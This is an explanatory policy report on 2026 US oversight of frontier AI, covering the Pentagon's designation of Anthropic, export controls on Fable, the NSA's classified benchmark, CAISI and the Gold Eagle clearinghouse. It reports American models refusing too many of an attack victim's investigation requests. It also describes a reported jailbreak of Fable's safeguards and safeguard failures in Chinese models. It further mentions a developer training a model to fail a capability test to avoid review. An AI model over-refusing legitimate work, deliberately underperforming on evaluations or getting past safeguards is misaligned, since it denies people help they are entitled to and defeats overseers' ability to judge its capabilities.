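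On 27 February, after Anthropic refused, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. His department's only written justification was a four-page memorandum by Undersecretary Emil Michael, which came after two of the three actions that Anthropic challenged. Trump and Hegseth made these decisions, and there seems to be no public evidence that the NSA or Cairncross took part.

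Two courts then reached different results because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. On 27 August the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, denied the company a fair process, and misapplied the first statute. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The judge added that the Pentagon could still choose its AI suppliers.

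On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute. That law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so that it stops working as intended, and the majority held that the person need not have a bad motive. It was enough that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

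The dispute was about what the Pentagon could do with a model it had bought, not whether the NSA could test one before release. But every developer shapes its models through training, so the majority's reading could apply to any supplier that insists on limits the Pentagon dislikes. Judge Henderson, who dissented, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

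The label does not stop a company from selling to the public, though. The Justice Department also told the California court that the designation challenged there would not prevent contractors from using Claude for non-Pentagon work, or even as a tool for writing military software, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. That scope was much narrower than what Hegseth had announced.

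### The export controls on Fable

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards meant to make it safe for general use. The US government and Britain's AISI had helped test the safeguards. Anthropic had told the government about the release date several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

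Officials were already unhappy about who had access to Mythos. They had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. The White House had first threatened export controls over foreign access to Mythos a couple of weeks before the June order to Anthropic, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The NSA was pushing for emergency controls even before Fable came out, according to a Washington Post report cited in Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026).

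On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Wiles, Bessent, Cairncross and others met on the morning of 12 June, and officials then held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Cairncross and Bessent urged Amodei to withdraw the model. He asked for more time and information but did not agree. A White House official said Amazon's findings had gone to the NSA and that officials felt they had "proof", according to Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026).

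Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. It required a licence before any foreign national, including those on Anthropic's staff, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. teiss reports that it also threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were American, so it switched off both models for everyone.

A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging the company to cooperate. A person close to Anthropic replied that the White House had simply set a 90-minute deadline without explaining the threat. Both sources have an interest in the dispute, but their accounts agree that officials wanted the model withdrawn, Anthropic did not consent, and the government then used a legal power.

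Lutnick signed the letter and Trump approved the decision, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers use Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026). Cairncross had no power over exports but was among the officials who pressed hardest for withdrawal. Less than two months later, he told the Black Hat conference that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation.

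The NSA's part is less certain, because the accounts of its early push for controls and its look at Amazon's findings both come from unnamed people. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that handles export controls, told Congress in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, not the NSA (S&P Global, 2026).

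#### Was the danger real?

Anthropic said the jailbreak consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), this turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could also find. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, thought the government's response was "way out of line" with what the report contained. More than 80 security executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter to Lutnick and Cairncross.

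Anthropic wanted its product back, and it was the company that showed Moussouris the report. But the government has published nothing to support its side, so the public evidence favours Anthropic on the technical question. The NSA or one of the other companies may still have found something worse. Lutnick lifted the last of the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

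#### Was the letter lawful?

Commerce often sends companies private letters telling them they need a licence for certain exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), these letters usually concern sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The letter to Anthropic, however, covered every foreign national.

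Lutnick cited a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about goods that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. But Anthropic's customers use its models remotely and never receive a copy. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export law. If Commerce already had this power, the bill would be largely unnecessary. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

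An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter. Anthropic itself complied and negotiated, and had its models back in under three weeks. A company in that position has little reason to spend months challenging the government's power in court, so the power can be almost as useful to the government even if its legal basis is doubtful.

The controls also came before the agencies could have had the order's classified tests running, as the Brennan Center notes, so they were not a penalty for refusing a Section 3 review. Anthropic had let the government test Fable before release and still lost the model, which suggests that cooperating with a review gives a developer limited protection.

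### Models reportedly rejected or pulled back

VandeHei reported on 6 December that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models. He also reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", but he did not say who made those decisions, so his article is not evidence that the NSA Director vetoed anything.

The claim may also be less new than it sounds. "Pulled back" would fairly describe what happened to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and loosely describe what happened to GPT-5.6, whose delay was public in June. But the claim comes right after VandeHei's remark about unreleased models, so he probably means at least some models the public hasn't heard of. He finds it unclear why the administration keeps this tougher regulation quiet, though he approves of how it handled the encryption scare that prompted his article.

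Two days later, the NSA denied that it was slowing AI. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the agency was responding to reports that it had asked companies to pause research into encryption. Whether anyone in the administration had rejected a finished model is a separate question.

VandeHei's report is plausible because the White House had already asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 and OpenAI had agreed. But a rejection is a bigger step than a two-week delay, and one article with unnamed sources is weak evidence for several rejections.

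### Is this regulation without rules or appeal?

The day after the export controls took effect, Axios quoted someone familiar with the matter calling the result "a de-facto licensing regime". An administration official also told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would need to go through the administration. That is hard to reconcile with the clause against preclearance in the order Trump had signed eleven days earlier.

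Critics object mainly to the lack of published rules. Applicants for ordinary licences can read the criteria and learn why they were turned down, but developers of frontier models cannot read the NSA's threshold. Ropes & Gray notes that the public had no chance to comment on the NSA's criteria. The framework is also unpublished, and the letter that took Fable offline gave Anthropic no details of the security concern. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone.

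The courts offer some protection, as the California ruling shows, but that final judgment came six months after Trump and Hegseth acted, while the Fable controls lasted 18 days. A developer that quietly agrees to hold back a model has even less protection, because there may be no formal order for a judge to review.

OpenAI agreed to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and called this a "short-term step" towards wider availability. Defenders of the arrangement can therefore say that developers consented, but consent means less when refusing is dangerous, and Kessler came close to saying that it was. When a congressman asked him whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, he answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway. His answer is much better evidence of pressure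 than VandeHei's article because he gave it on the record.

No developer is publicly known to have declined a Section 3 review and faced consequences for it. Anthropic got into trouble for refusing contract terms and for refusing to withdraw a model it had already released. Its relations with the administration were also unusually bad, though Sacks denied that the Pentagon dispute had anything to do with the export controls. A company on better terms with the White House might be able to decline without serious consequences.

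No law requires a developer to wait for the NSA before releasing a model. Even Lutnick's letter did not forbid Americans to use Fable. A developer that sold only to vetted businesses and knew who their users were might have kept its American customers. But a company with hundreds of millions of users could make very little use of this freedom on the afternoon the letter arrived.

The best defence of quiet requests is speed. Officials went from Jassy's warning to a worldwide shutdown in a little over a day, while writing a regulation can take months. If Fable had been as dangerous as they believed, waiting for a rule would have been foolish. But officials can also act quickly under rules they have published beforehand. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could identify the technical features that worry it and publish a control on every model that has them. The NSA could keep its test questions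 secret while the White House published who decides, how long a decision may take and how a developer can contest it.

Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, provided Congress sets up a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. Kessler told the July hearing that he expected more rules on frontier models but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

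## Secret tests by the NSA or published tests by a civilian body

Critics of the NSA's review mostly accept that parts of it have to stay secret. They disagree with the White House about how much secrecy is needed, and some doubt that an intelligence agency should have so much control over the tests.

### What is classified and what is merely unpublished

Executive Order 14409 makes the benchmarking process classified. According to The Next Web, the threshold is classified too, and developers learn it only "as appropriate". The order is unclear about who decides what is appropriate. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, reads the order as giving that decision to the NSA Director, and the White House text is loose enough to allow this reading. His office reproduced the letter in which he makes this argument in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI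 Models* (2026). If he is right, the NSA Director decides both whether a model is covered and whether its developer may see the assessment.

The voluntary framework is unpublished, though a White House official has described it as unclassified. Forlini reports that various smaller companies attended the August briefing on it alongside the big developers, so it was less exclusive than some critics imply. But five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August to ask how the process worked.

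Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Forlini could not establish whether the White House withheld the framework because it was worried about national security, because it did not want outside researchers' opinions, or for some other reason. The White House calls the framework unclassified and does not seem to have argued publicly that releasing it would harm security.

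### Did the White House stop CAISI from publishing?

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, used to publish some of its findings. On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports while agencies carried out the order. The officials included National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, according to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was to continue testing models internally.

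The Journal relied on unnamed sources. CNN gave a similar account and added that CAISI could not attend meetings with other agencies. The two outlets may have spoken to the same people. White House spokesperson Liz Huston did not deny the Journal's report and said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. On 30 June, Budd took the reports seriously enough to ask Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish again "to the extent possible".

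Some assessments were still published during the pause. On 17 July NIST, the centre's parent body, released *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), about an open-weight model from a Chinese company. That month CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also published a joint preliminary assessment of another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, quotes the joint assessment in a letter to the Commerce Secretary. It found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting to develop exploits.

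In November an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. This is consistent with the July releases if publication stopped again afterwards, or if the reporter meant assessments of American models. The most likely explanation is that officials ordered a pause and then allowed exceptions for Chinese models, since the assessments known to have come out after the order cover only Chinese models.

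Khanna also cites reports that CAISI's latest assessments left out whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. The administration's own AI Action Plan had told CAISI to publish such evaluations where appropriate. If the reports are right, fear of helping hackers cannot explain the omission, because knowing how a Chinese model answers questions about Tiananmen Square does not help anyone break into a network.

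### The case for secrecy

#### Developers can train on published tests

If test questions circulate, they can end up in a model's training data and raise its score without improving its ability. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Max Fenkell of Scale AI says that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests and that governments therefore need their own. The problem is real, though Scale sells such tests.

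In a test of dangerous abilities, training a model on the questions would make it look more dangerous than it is, which few developers would want. The greater risk is that a developer hoping to avoid a review could train its model to fail the test. Keeping the questions secret addresses both problems.

Secrecy about the threshold is harder to defend on this ground. A developer that knew the threshold could stop just below it, but the order already lets developers ask whether a model under development is covered. A patient company could therefore submit several versions and work out roughly where the threshold is.

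#### Results could help thieves choose a target

A foreign intelligence service would want to know which American model is best at hacking, so that it could steal that model or train a cheaper one on its answers. Budd, who wants CAISI to publish more, also warns about theft by adversaries.

The developers already disclose most of this information. Anthropic publicly described what Mythos could do on the day it announced the model, and OpenAI publishes its own ratings, so a secret NSA score cannot hide which company is ahead. Secrecy is more useful before the developer has announced anything, because news of a determination would reveal that an exceptional model existed and that the government might soon have access to it. This reason mostly disappears once the model is on sale, though a detailed breakdown of the attacks it does best could stay sensitive for longer.

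#### The tests may contain NSA secrets

To make a test realistic, the NSA could copy networks it has studied abroad, or include flaws that it knows about and the software's maker does not. Publishing such a test would show foreign governments which of their systems the agency understands, and might lead them to fix the flaws it uses.

Outsiders do not know whether the NSA's benchmark contains anything like this. If it does, that is the best reason to classify the benchmark, because even a general description of the targets could reveal something. But the agency could keep the sensitive tasks in one part and build the rest from ordinary commercial software.

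#### Attackers could use the tests themselves

Detailed tests of hacking ability could give malicious actors a "roadmap" for evaluating or improving their own systems, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. Anyone who got a copy of AISI's Zero Energy network, for example, would save months of work. Criminals can already practise on real companies, so a copy would probably help someone training a model most, because training requires thousands of attempts and an automatic way to score them.

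All four arguments concern the contents or results of the tests. None is a reason to hide how long a review may take, which office a developer should contact or how it can challenge a decision. The usual case for classification therefore does little to justify the White House's decision to keep the framework private.

### What secrecy costs

#### Nobody outside can find a mistake

If the threshold is too high, dangerous models will reach the public without special handling, and if it is too low, harmless updates will wait for unnecessary reviews. Outsiders cannot detect either mistake. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order* adds that such black-box decisions are difficult to contest.

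Even competent testers make mistakes. AISI disclosed the setup error in its Zero Energy test along with the results, so readers could allow for it. The NSA may be just as careful, but if its staff miss an error of this kind in a secret test, nobody else can correct the conclusion.

#### Defenders and customers have less to plan with

The GLM-5.2 assessment is a good example of how a published test can help defenders. Z.ai released the model on 16 June. CAISI found that its cyber skill was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, and that its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released the previous December. The Chinese model was therefore about four months behind the US models in cyber skill and six months behind overall.

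CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits, and noted that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards anyway. A hospital's security chief could conclude that anyone with suitable computers can now make unrestricted use of the hacking skill that a leading American model had in February, and could take this into account when deciding how quickly to replace old equipment.

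Outsiders can also examine how CAISI reached its findings. CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives margins of error and explains its methods in appendices. One chart compares models on a scale where 400 points mean a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task, so a model that solved half of a set of tasks would solve about 91% of them with 400 more points. The NSA's tests may be better, but a hospital cannot use the results if the NSA keeps them secret.

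Customers have a similar problem because, as Campus Technology points out, they will not know which tests the government ran, what counted as passing or how models compared. "Passing" is also misleading. A finding that a model is below the threshold means only that it is not exceptionally good at hacking, and a covered model may be safe for a business to buy. Without an official explanation, some customers will probably treat the NSA's finding as a safety certificate.

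The five senators also argued in their letter that customers and allied governments may adopt Chinese models as insurance if they cannot predict whether Washington will restrict American ones (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). This is plausible, but the evidence in the letter is weak. The senators note that the share price of a Chinese laboratory, which they do not name, roughly doubled after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models offline on 12 June. If they mean Z.ai, its release of GLM-5.2 four days later may explain the rise just as well.

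The senators also point out that the company that OpenAI's models hacked in July had to use a Chinese model to investigate, because American models refused too many of its requests. This shows that strict safeguards can hinder the investigation of an attack. The senators suggest that American developers are overcorrecting because they cannot tell what the government wants, but the senators offer no evidence that this caused the refusals. A published benchmark would not have prevented the June shutdown, which began with a report that users could get round Fable's safeguards. The senators' evidence better supports their other request, for published rules on when the government may restrict a model and how a company can appeal.

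#### Favouritism is hard to rule out

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from the free-market group Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. They argued that rules shared only with the largest companies could disadvantage smaller and open-source laboratories and lead to "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control over its regulators.

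Their letter gives no example, but Politico reported one that partly fits, according to Campus Technology. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google jointly asked the government to let developers continue A/B testing during a model's development without interference, and the White House agreed. In A/B testing, a company gives different versions of a product to different users and compares the results. The concession could therefore let some members of the public use a version the government has not reviewed.

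The concession may be sensible, since companies run these tests constantly and most of the changes are small. Asking the companies with the most advanced models how they work is not improper either. But three competitors helped write the rules that will apply to them, and the smaller laboratories that might have objected cannot read those rules.

### Publishing the method but not the questions

The two sides are closer than their language suggests. The 28 organisations accept that the government may withhold parts of the framework for confidentiality or national security. The senators asked for an unclassified answer "with a classified annex if necessary".

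CAISI has already tried something in between with chemistry. In October Scale AI published DualChem, a test it developed with CAISI to measure how much a model helps people with chemistry that has both harmless and dangerous uses. Experts put together 600 questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale then tested about 30 frontier models, which typically got about half the questions right. The best got about 67% right.

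The test also revealed a weakness in the models' safeguards. Scale expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but found no such pattern. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a dangerous use. Scale kept the test data private so that developers could not train on it, but FedScoop could still report the results. NIST has taken a similar approach. Kelley (2026) reported in July, in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, that NIST's platform grades models on exclusive data.

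It would be harder to describe a hacking test without giving away much. A chemistry test can be described by its subjects, but a useful description of a simulated network has to mention its defences and the attacker's starting point. AISI did publish those details for Zero Energy, though, and outsiders used them to argue about what the results meant. The NSA could publish the same details for any part of its benchmark that does not draw on intelligence.

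The agency could also describe its threshold in words, as OpenAI does in its public definition of "Critical" cyber capability, which contains no test questions or passing score. If the NSA published a similar definition, defenders would know what a covered model is, and developers would learn little that they could not guess. The government could name each covered model after its public release, when there is less reason to hide the finding.

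None of this would let the public check whether the NSA had applied its method correctly. Somebody outside the agency would have to see the classified part to check that.

### The NSA, CAISI and the British institute

| | NSA | CAISI | Britain's AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Breaks into foreign networks and defends military ones | Has tested frontier models since its days as the AI Safety Institute | Builds its own test networks and finds flaws in developers' safeguards |
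| Secret work | Routine | Leads unclassified tests, but its agreements allow classified ones | Gets help from the National Cyber Security Centre |
| Annual cost | Reportedly billions for testing, unconfirmed | $10 million budget | Budget of about $80 million |
| Independence | May want to use the models it tests | Reportedly answers informally to a White House office | A government body with no direct regulatory powers |
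| Published results | None from the classified benchmark | Two Chinese models in July 2026 | Detailed results on leading American models |

#### Expertise and access

CAISI had working relationships with the main developers before the order. It made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. It had since renegotiated the two older agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The May agreements cover tests both before and after a model's release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

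The work evidently continued after the Commerce Department deleted the May announcement, which Rozen confirmed for Reuters, since CAISI tested GPT-5.6 in June.

Officials disagree about which agency is better equipped. CNN's sources said some in the administration favoured the NSA, while others thought its rules on sensitive information would complicate the work and that only CAISI had the right staff. VandeHei says the same of the NSA's staff, but probably has a different skill in mind. The NSA knows more than CAISI about what a real attack requires, but less about testing AI models with their developers.

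The industry's preference is also disputed. One of Politico's sources said in May that industry officials wanted the intelligence agencies to lead, but CNN reports that much of the industry considers CAISI the natural point of contact. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI publicly proposed in June making a stronger CAISI the government's main evaluator of frontier models. This is better evidence of OpenAI's position than an unnamed person's summary of what companies want.

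Britain's AISI has a better public record than CAISI. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. CAISI may have found flaws that the companies did not credit publicly, especially while officials were discouraging it from communicating with the public. Altman praised the government's technical abilities after CAISI tested GPT-5.6, but his company was waiting for permission to release the model, so his praise is weaker evidence than a list of specific flaws.

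#### Money and staff

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. That is about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Kratsios told a House committee that testers are hard to recruit because they can earn much more in the private sector, and agreed that CAISI could use more money.

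The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the job after four days in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Given these problems, the centre could not simply take over the NSA's tests, even if it had the necessary clearances.

#### Independence

A civilian tester is not necessarily independent. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could be right, because an office that depends on the president for its budget has a reason to avoid embarrassing him.

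The NSA has a conflict of interest because it might want to use a model that it has just found dangerous. CAISI does not have that conflict, since it has no hacking operations. It has a different one because its parent department promotes American business, and a damaging finding about an American model could reduce its maker's sales. Publishing results partly addresses this, since outside researchers can then notice if a government tester is consistently more lenient toward its own country's companies.

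#### Trust abroad

Foreign governments have reason to doubt what the NSA tells them about American software, because its job includes spying on them. They also cannot examine its tests. CAISI should find it easier to persuade them, but its official duties do not help. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, whose title is the centre's new name, lists among those duties guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology and ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards. Britain was still willing to test Kimi K3 with the centre.

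The British arrangement is the best evidence that testing for hacking ability does not require a secret agency. AISI is not an intelligence agency, but Transformer describes close links between its staff and the rest of the government, including GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA. The National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, reviewed the design of Zero Energy. AISI therefore had help from people who understand real attacks, and it still published its results.

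AISI's example does not show that the United States could declassify everything. AISI's results do not trigger special handling under anything like Executive Order 14409, so developers have less reason to manipulate them. GCHQ may also run its own secret tests. In an equivalent American arrangement, CAISI would run and publish a broad set of cyber tests with the NSA's advice, while the NSA would keep a smaller classified set for the questions that only it can ask. Budd asked for something close to this when he urged the administration to let the two agencies work together.

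### An outside check on the secret part

In an October paper for the Federation of American Scientists, Liu proposes keeping the benchmark classified and bringing in outsiders with clearances. Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Treasury and CISA formally help set the threshold, but the objection is fair in practice because the Treasury is unlikely to know enough about hacking to overrule the NSA.

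The paper proposes that the Pentagon choose assessors from the federally funded research and development centres, organisations that do specialised research for the government under long-term contracts. Its candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. They have secure buildings and suitable staff, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal is modelled on FedRAMP, the programme through which the government vets cloud services before agencies use them.

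This is a good way to find technical errors without publishing secrets, but it is less convincing as a guarantee of independence. The centres would be independent of the developers but not of the Pentagon, which funds them and is the NSA's parent department. Liu counts their existing relationships with the agencies building the benchmark as an advantage, but an assessor may hesitate to tell a long-standing customer that its test is badly designed. Requiring the assessors to send their findings to the congressional intelligence committees as well would reduce this problem.

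Liu acknowledges that another layer of review would take time and money. The delay could be small if the assessors checked the benchmark once or twice a year and re-examined a sample of past determinations, instead of joining every 30-day review. The paper also proposes public criteria for trusted partners, which NIST would write in consultation with the NSA and CISA.

### Whom Congress would put in charge

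The main House proposals favour the civilian centre. H.R. 9363, sponsored by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would establish CAISI in law and give it $20 million a year. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June. Obernolte thinks the centre needs about $100 million a year. He offered an amendment to provide that amount, but withdrew it because nobody could yet say how much work the centre would have.

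He and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have also drafted a much broader bill, the Great American AI Act. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that the bill would make CAISI the federal government's technical authority on frontier AI. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports that CAISI would get $300 million over three years, which matches Obernolte's estimate.

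This draft takes almost the opposite approach to the executive order. Developers would have to publish a safety framework and report on their testing, with independent verification, but would not need government approval to release a model. The auditing and transparency rules would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. When the Institute for Law & AI analysed the proposal, it was a discussion draft that nobody had formally introduced.

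The draft also includes an older bipartisan measure that would have the Commerce Secretary appoint CAISI's director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The measure would make the centre harder to abolish, but would not necessarily protect its director. Congress would have to add a fixed term or limits on dismissal to prevent another four-day tenure.

Anthropic wants private evaluators to have a larger role. In June it asked Congress to require independent safety testing of the most powerful models and to let the government block or delay dangerous releases, Quartz (2026) reported. The proposal would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, among other conditions. Unlike the NSA's threshold, a count of operations is easy to publish and check, but it measures the computing used to train a model, not the model's ability to hack.

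In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence under the draft, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A judge, not the NSA Director, would therefore make the final decision on stopping a release. Anthropic said it would rewrite the provision on overriding state laws.

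Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune were still preparing a Senate bill in September. It was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027, according to sources cited in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026).

Putting CAISI into law would not by itself end the NSA's tests. The NSA's role in the review comes from an executive order, which would stay in force unless Congress overrode it or a president revoked it. CAISI and the NSA could then reach different conclusions about the same model, but only CAISI could publish its reasons.

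## Who learns of the software flaws that AI finds

A model that is good at hacking finds flaws in other people's software, and somebody has to decide who learns of them. Executive Order 14409 set up a clearinghouse to get such flaws repaired. US agencies also have a much older procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which lets them keep some flaws secret and use them for spying. No published rule covers how the two interact when a government tester uses a company's unreleased model to find a flaw.

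### The Treasury's clearinghouse

Section 2(d) of the order gave the Treasury 30 days, until 2 July, to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse is meant to keep companies and agencies from scanning the same software twice, find and confirm flaws, and decide which to repair first. It cannot order repairs. In the White House text, it "coordinates and prioritizes remediation", and AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily.

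The order gives no reason for putting the Treasury in charge. CISA was the more obvious choice because it already ran the government's main programme for reporting flaws to software makers. But CISA was short of staff, and Bessent had pressed hard for the order. Mullin's point about financial gain sounds more like a defence of the decision than the reason for it.

The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle and said it was already taking in reports. On a press call, a senior official said that industry and government engineers would sort and fix the flaws, and that closed models such as Mythos would help find them. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped build the intake system, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

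Much of Gold Eagle is a way to submit reports in bulk to VINCE, a system that CISA already had. VINCE is a Carnegie Mellon platform where people who find flaws can deal privately with the companies that must fix them. Gold Eagle takes in large numbers of AI-generated reports, checks them, removes duplicates and passes the rest to software makers through VINCE. CISA tells anyone with an ordinary report to keep using VINCE directly, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). CISA and the Treasury had launched the reporting tool by mid-August, according to Jamison's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026).

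Removing duplicate reports is useful. If five companies run similar models on the same open-source library, its maintainer, who may be a volunteer, could get five long reports about one mistake. But Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* argues that defenders are now limited by their capacity to confirm flaws, fix them and absorb the patches, not by their capacity to find them. Luta Security, Katie Moussouris's company, compared a clearinghouse without internal processes for handling reports to "an organism without a digestive system".

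The White House promised patching "at a speed and scale never seen before". Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts called the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. Their judgement seems fair. The White House does not appear to have published the number of flaws that Gold Eagle has helped to repair, which would be the simplest way to prove the experts wrong.

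### What companies fear from sharing

A collection of confirmed, unpatched flaws would be a valuable target for a foreign intelligence service. When Gold Eagle started, its administrators were still building a way to share flaws without leaks, The Record reported. The administration had not specified how it would protect sensitive data or which agency would handle daily operations, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). A breach of a Treasury system later in the year is unlikely to have eased concerns, whether or not the intruders reached Gold Eagle. After the breach, four financial regulators had to answer questions about cybersecurity at a House hearing, according to Bracken's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (2026).

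Companies also worry about lawsuits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 limits the liability of companies that share threat information with the government or each other, gives them some protection from antitrust claims and regulatory enforcement, and keeps what they share confidential. The senior official on the July press call said that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without the Act. The Act was due to expire on 30 September, and a stopgap extended it only to 11 December, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to last through 2035.

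Even with the law in place, Wiley advises companies to check that it covers everything they do through Gold Eagle. For anything it doesn't cover, they would have to rely on whatever contract governs their participation.

Banks have a particular reason for caution because the Treasury also houses the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026), supervisors may eventually mention the programme in their guidance on managing vulnerabilities. A bank that had not joined might then struggle to explain why to its examiner. The legal protections would be of little help because they cover what a bank shares, not its decision to stay out.

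The NSA may also be a concern because it both advises on the clearinghouse and breaks into foreign computers. The order contains no promise that the agency will not use the reports for such break-ins.

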